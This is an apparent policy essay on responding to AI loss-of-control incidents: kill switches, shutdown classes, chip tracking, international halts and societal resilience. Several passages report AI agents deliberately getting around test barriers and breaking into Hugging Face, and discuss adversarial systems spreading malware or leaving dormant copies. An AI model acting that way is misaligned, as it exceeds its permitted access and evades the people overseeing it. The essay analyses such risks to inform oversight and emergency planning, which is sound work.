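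For now, nearly all the useful work has to happen before the theft. Afterwards, the developer can warn likely targets, and governments can try to limit the thief's supply of chips. A state might keep the stolen model for its own use, while a criminal group might sell it or post it online. Posting it would be much like open publication, except that the developer wouldn't have chosen it.

Publishing a model's weights gives many more people access to them and can't be undone, but the developer can choose to wait. Waiting also lets selected defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. The MIRI researchers see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of open models with high-risk capabilities. The obstacles are political and economic, since open models let outsiders study AI and give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. An open-weight model also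 reportedly helped Hugging Face's defenders in July. A ban on all open models would therefore be excessive, and a rule limited to models above a capability threshold makes more sense.

### When the company is the problem

A company that knowingly passes a threshold in its own safety framework needs someone who can overrule its leaders. It doesn't need better tests, because the framework has already produced the warning, and it probably has a working off switch.

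American law gives outsiders little power to do that, and even the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not apply until the model had caused an incident. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because it holds a company to the level of risk it said it would accept. An outside authority would also need to learn of the breach quickly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends disclosure channels and protection for employees who speak up.

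A company is probably more likely to interpret a threshold in its own favor than to breach it openly. Anthropic and METR, for example, disagreed over whether the July models might have crossed an early warning level. A regulator that could act only on a knowing breach would have to prove what executives believed. Requiring an outside review whenever a model comes close to a threshold would be easier.

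### When switching off does the damage

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, transport and communications in the United States. They compare this with the 1990s, when connecting systems to the internet created cyber threats that utilities still struggle with. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course. Data centers in turn depend on power, water and telecommunications. If a model helps run the grid that supplies its own data center, cutting power to that center could disrupt the supply to everyone else.

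Suppose a faulty model causes four serious errors a day across a group of hospitals and takes ten days to repair. If the hospitals keep using it, they can expect 40 errors. If they switch it off and untrained staff take over, making ten errors a day, they can expect 100. If staff have practised the manual procedure and make one error a day, they can expect ten. Whether a shutdown is harmful or clearly right therefore depends on how well staff have prepared, and no regulator can order that preparation on the day.

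Drills can reveal who is unprepared. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an older campaign post, suggests turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. Five minutes of Anthropic's sales, at its third-quarter rate, is only about $640,000, but a hospital might barely notice such a short gap. A much better test would be to turn the model off at one hospital at a time for a full working day, while keeping it ready to return.

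Pendleton and colleagues want these protections in place now, before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. That seems right for the manual fallback in particular, because a utility can buy a second model in a month but may need years to replace the operators who knew how to run the plant without AI.

### How the answer changes with severity

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy covers only loss of control that threatens catastrophe. It first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, then divides the costly ones into accidental and adversarial losses. An accidental loss comes from the way systems are connected, as when many AI agents interact too fast for people to intervene. In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

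Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. Adversarial incidents call for escalation, in which officials authorise harsher measures one at a time and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher divides the responses into three classes.

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
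|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures, up to one facility | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting national networks into sections | Shutting down networks and denying computing power, with help from other countries |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

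The paper includes a Class 0 example that resembles the July breach. An agent in a data center spreads malicious software over the internet, staff notice and end the run, and the developer stops testing that model or moves the tests somewhere more secure. Most of the six dangers above would start in Class 0, where a company can handle most of the response. Stolen or published weights could move to Class 1 fairly quickly, because no single company controls the machines they run on. Government powers and international agreements then matter much more.

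Gruetzemacher suggests that officials move up a class once the damage is roughly as large as the damage the stronger response would do. This is a sensible guard against overreaction, but it leaves out uncertainty. Suppose shutting down a network costs $10 billion, there is a 20 percent chance that the alarm is real, and the shutdown would avert half the harm. The harm still to come would have to exceed

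$10 billion ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = $100 billion

before the shutdown was worthwhile. Damage so far can also be a poor guide to damage still to come. If it doubles every day, a total of $10 billion was only about $10 million ten days earlier, when a much milder response might have been enough.

Even after an adversarial system is contained, it may have left dormant copies elsewhere, so reconnecting the network could restart the incident. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the threat neutralised before anyone lifts the restrictions, though he concedes that this may be very difficult. Hospitals and food suppliers might have to cope with the restrictions for weeks.

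If regaining control would be impossible, no emergency plan helps, and the only useful measures are those that keep an incident from reaching that stage. Gruetzemacher proposes, for example, that people be able to shut down all large power plants by physical means that software cannot bypass, and that autonomous robots stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly authorises them. For this danger, physical measures come first, but engineers must install them years ahead. He also wants experts to list every assumption that regaining control depends on, but nobody could be sure the list was complete, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage the work.

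His distinction between accident and adversary is also hard to apply during an incident. OpenAI's agents deliberately got around barriers, but they seem to have done it mainly to succeed in a test, and no designer of an automatic breaker could count on knowing their motives in time. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and acknowledges that telling the two types apart matters greatly in practice. Until responders can do that reliably, they should probably treat an unexplained incident as adversarial as long as the response would do little harm if it were an accident. For example, they could isolate one test system for a day, even though the cause might turn out to be a faulty script.

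Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that companies' frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers also had no agreed list of warning signs. OpenAI's new stopping rule partly fills this gap for one company, but an official deciding whether to move from Class 0 to Class 1 still has little guidance. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They recommend shared criteria for detection, mandatory reporting and regular exercises.

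China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This shows that officials take the risk seriously, but not that they could stop a rogue system.

A slower danger may never trigger any of these responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that gradual loss of control is more likely than sudden loss. In Gruetzemacher's "slow capture", for example, people depend on AI in more and more sectors and forget how to manage without it. Each step looks harmless, so there is no obvious moment to stop. The switch would still work, but using it would do so much damage that nobody would dare. Fallbacks and staff training are the best protection here, as they are for a single faulty model in a hospital.

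### The case for being able to halt AI development

The MIRI researchers want governments to prepare the technical tools for a coordinated international halt. They think governments may act only after an emergency has caused substantial harm, and that the tools won't exist by then unless work starts early. Most of these tools concern chips, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips that few factories can make.

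The paper lists 35 measures, from inspecting data centers to protecting whistleblowers. It grades 15 as technically ready, 12 as needing significant effort, and eight as lacking a functional prototype. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centers and verify that a chip factory had closed. The eight measures without a prototype include several of the harder tasks, such as using features built into chips to monitor how they are used.

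Its simplest plan is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries could check compliance fairly easily, since chip factories are large, expensive and few. But existing chips would keep working. The MIRI researchers cited a 2025 forecast that the world's computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years. On that forecast, delaying the moratorium by two years would leave about ten times as much computing power in place.

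Computing power also has to remain a bottleneck. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After three years, about 370 chips would be enough. A lasting halt would therefore also have to restrict research, and perhaps ordinary computers. The paper's options include tracking key researchers and monitoring their work. It acknowledges that this would greatly expand governments' authority, and argues that acting early could avoid more intrusive controls later.

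That argument is persuasive for chip tracking but much less so for surveillance of researchers. Records of where advanced chips are would help officials find a rogue system even if no country ever agreed to a halt. Surveillance would do serious harm from the first day, and governments could easily misuse it. The political premise is the weakest. Being able to verify a halt makes an agreement easier, but it does not remove every reason for the US Treasury's view that America can't pause because China won't.

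### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making models safe and restricting who gets them will not be enough.

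*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that limiting which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It proposed instead reducing the harm from a given level of AI use by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) added that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, which is another common-cause failure.

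The premise about slow organisations holds up well for many uses of AI. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new drugs, which AI may help discover much faster but which still need years of clinical trials. The premise holds up less well for an agent that breaks in. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a robot that broke the law to fetch paperclips would face "immediate shutdown and redesign", and that systems would have to prove themselves in minor tasks before anyone trusted them with important ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without first earning its trust, and their shutdown was far from immediate. However, Hugging Face's own defenses ended the intrusion, which supports the case for resilience.

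Frontier companies keep some of their strongest models for internal use or for approved customers, sometimes for months, so the most capable models are not always widely available. This delay gives defenders time to prepare, even if similar models eventually spread. Restricting a new model can therefore complement preparing for its spread, as long as defenders use the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They expect three to be useful whatever AI turns out to be like, including measures such as stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group, which includes open model releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That approach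 works for most policies in the group, such as having several regulators instead of one, but not for publishing the weights of a very dangerous model, because a government that changed its mind could not get them back.

Gruetzemacher supports resilience for a different reason, which is that leaders will be more willing to shut down the network or the grid in an emergency if people can manage without them for a while. He calls this path politically easier than slowing AI development. But he writes that no country has acted on research into feeding its people after a global catastrophe, so resilience may be hard to fund even if it is easy to support.

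### Is a "kill switch" the wrong idea?

The July breach largely supports Eran Kahana's view that a kill switch is useless without policies set in advance, because staff who had seen a real warning let the evaluation continue. Many businesses that use agents are also unprepared. In a Deloitte survey cited in a 2026 RAND paper, only one in five companies that were rapidly expanding their use of AI claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

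But his claim is too strong for simple cases. Nobody writing an ordinary policy would have foreseen the June order to Anthropic, yet the company carried it out quickly because it controlled the service and the government had told it what to do. Planning matters most when several people could act and none of them is sure it is their job. Policies also can't replace a missing switch. In the Brown University scenario, the model's developer could have had an excellent plan and still been unable to reach the leased machines.

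Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the metaphor of a single switch is "reductive" for such a complex web of technologies. OpenAI's experience supports this, since the company took ten days to find and stop every use of the models involved. The same problem appears on a larger scale in the shutdown ladder, where each rung has different owners.

Some people who campaign for an AI "kill switch" have in mind several measures rather than a single switch. ControlAI describes its proposal as mainly a set of procedures, and Kahana speaks of "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. The AI Kill Switch Act requires several separate controls. "Kill switch" is a fair description for one model on one company's service. The phrase does most harm when it leads lawmakers to regulate only the developer and forget the data center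 operator.

### Do the instruments compete?

These instruments compete for money and attention, and sometimes they conflict directly. Strict isolation makes it harder for outside evaluators to see what a company is doing. A halt is easier to enforce when there are few developers, but Narayanan and Kapoor want more developers so that society doesn't depend on any one of them.

A trusted switch could also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose a company runs ten dangerous tests a year, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious escape. It can expect one escape every ten years. If it installs a switch that stops nine escapes in ten, the expected rate falls to one every 100 years. If its leaders then feel safe enough to run 100 tests a year, the rate returns to one every ten years. And if the switch stops only half the escapes, the company can expect one every two years, five times as many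 as before it installed the switch.

No one has measured how large this effect is in AI companies. In the 2026 incidents, testers removed a model's usual protections while relying on a sandbox or on precautions that had been adequate for earlier models. This is consistent with the effect, but the testers may just have made mistakes. The best precaution is the nuclear engineers' rule that a working safeguard does not excuse a missing one. A company should also credit its switch only with what realistic tests have shown it can do, and count the extra tests it runs because the switch exists.

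Resilience could have the same side effect. A hospital with a good fallback is safer if the model fails, but its managers may then trust the model with more patients. That can be reasonable, because we make AI safer partly so that we can use it more. It becomes a problem when the people who choose to take the extra risk are not the ones who would be harmed.

It is harder to judge whether safety frameworks delay law. A company can tell lawmakers that it already has a framework and that statutes would be clumsy, but the frameworks also gave legislators something to build on. The frameworks probably sped up laws on openness and may have slowed laws that limit how dangerous a model can be. The ban that New York dropped from its RAISE Act may be an example of this slowing, but companies might have opposed it just as successfully without the frameworks.

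Experts weren't very hopeful about law even before the failures of 2026. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) found limited optimism among 24 American specialists who rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The panel was small and answered before most of the events that have since changed the debate, but its doubts are still a reason to keep voluntary measures while waiting for a statute.

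### What stays useful if the forecasts are wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on catastrophe from AI, because there is no set of similar past events to count. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. CNAS (2025) also treats the uncertainty as a reason to prepare to respond quickly.

| Measure | If AI is less dangerous than feared | If AI is more dangerous than expected |
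|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks for hospitals and utilities | Useful in ordinary outages | Make an emergency shutdown bearable |
| Stronger security for weights | Protects valuable trade secrets | Keeps dangerous models from thieves |
| Incident reports and protected whistleblowers | Reveal ordinary faults | Give earlier warning |
| Tracking advanced chips | Helps enforce export rules, at some cost in privacy | Helps find rogue systems and verify a halt |
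| Publishing the most capable weights | Spreads research and competition | Causes harm that nobody can reverse |
| A long international halt | Gives up large benefits | May be the only measure that is enough |

The measures in the first three rows are worth taking under almost any forecast, which is a strong reason to begin with them, but they may not be enough. If a future system could make regaining control impossible, only a decision not to build or run it would protect a country, however good its fallbacks and incident reports were. Someone who thinks this is likely will reasonably want a halt sooner than someone who expects AI to cause many smaller accidents.

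They can still agree on much of the order. Companies can isolate dangerous tests, list every copy of their models and adopt a stopping rule within weeks, and these steps would have helped with the failures that have already happened. Secure sites, manual fallbacks and chip tracking take years, so work on them has to start before anyone knows how badly they will be needed. Meanwhile, legislatures should decide who may order a halt, since a company that has ignored its own threshold is unlikely to halt voluntarily. Developers of the most capable models should publish the weights only after outside testers have had time to look for dangers and defenders have had time to repair what the models can attack.
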